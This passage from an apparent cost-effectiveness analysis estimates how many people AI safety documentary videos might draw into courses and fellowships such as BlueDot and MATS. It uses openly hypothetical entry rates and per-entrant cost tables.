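At 120 viewer minutes per dollar, $100,000 buys 12 million minutes, or 1.2 million views of ten minutes each. If every 100,000 views lead one person to enter a course or fellowship they would not otherwise have entered, the $100,000 produces 12 entrants at about $8,300 each. If it takes a million views to produce one entrant, the same money produces 1.2 entrants at about $83,000 each.

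| Extra entrants per million views | Entrants from $100,000 | Cost per entrant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | $830 |
| 10 | 12 | $8,300 |
| 1 | 1.2 | $83,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | $830,000 |

All four rates are invented, and nobody has published a measured one. The *AI 2027* video achieved about 525 viewer minutes per dollar. Using that figure instead of 120 would divide every cost in the table by a little over four, while moving up or down one row changes the cost by a factor of ten. Even a crude measurement of the entry rate would therefore improve the estimate much more than better data on viewing time or production budgets.

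Program capacity gives some idea of which rates are possible. At one entrant per 100,000 views, the first two documentaries together would have produced 116 extra entrants. BlueDot has trained thousands of people and could have absorbed that many without anyone noticing, but MATS could not, because its largest cohort was about that size.

A figure of $8,300 per entrant therefore makes sense for a course that can expand, but for a fellowship with a fixed number of places, it would be the cost of replacing one fellow with another.

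The cost of the program must also be added. At the $30 an hour that MATS paid in winter 2023–24, the stipend for ten 40-hour weeks comes to $12,000, before housing, offices and staff. Suppose a funder pays for both the video and an additional place, and one in four fellows enters an AI safety career they would not otherwise have had. The cost per added career is then about $81,000 at the higher entry rate, with two-fifths of it spent on the video. At the lower rate it is about $381,000, with almost nine-tenths spent on the video.

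A funder in the first situation could do as much by improving the fellowship as by finding cheaper videos, while a funder in the second should examine the videos closely. Tracked links would give a first indication of which situation applies, and a randomized holdout would give a better one. Either would cost very little compared with a $160,000 documentary.
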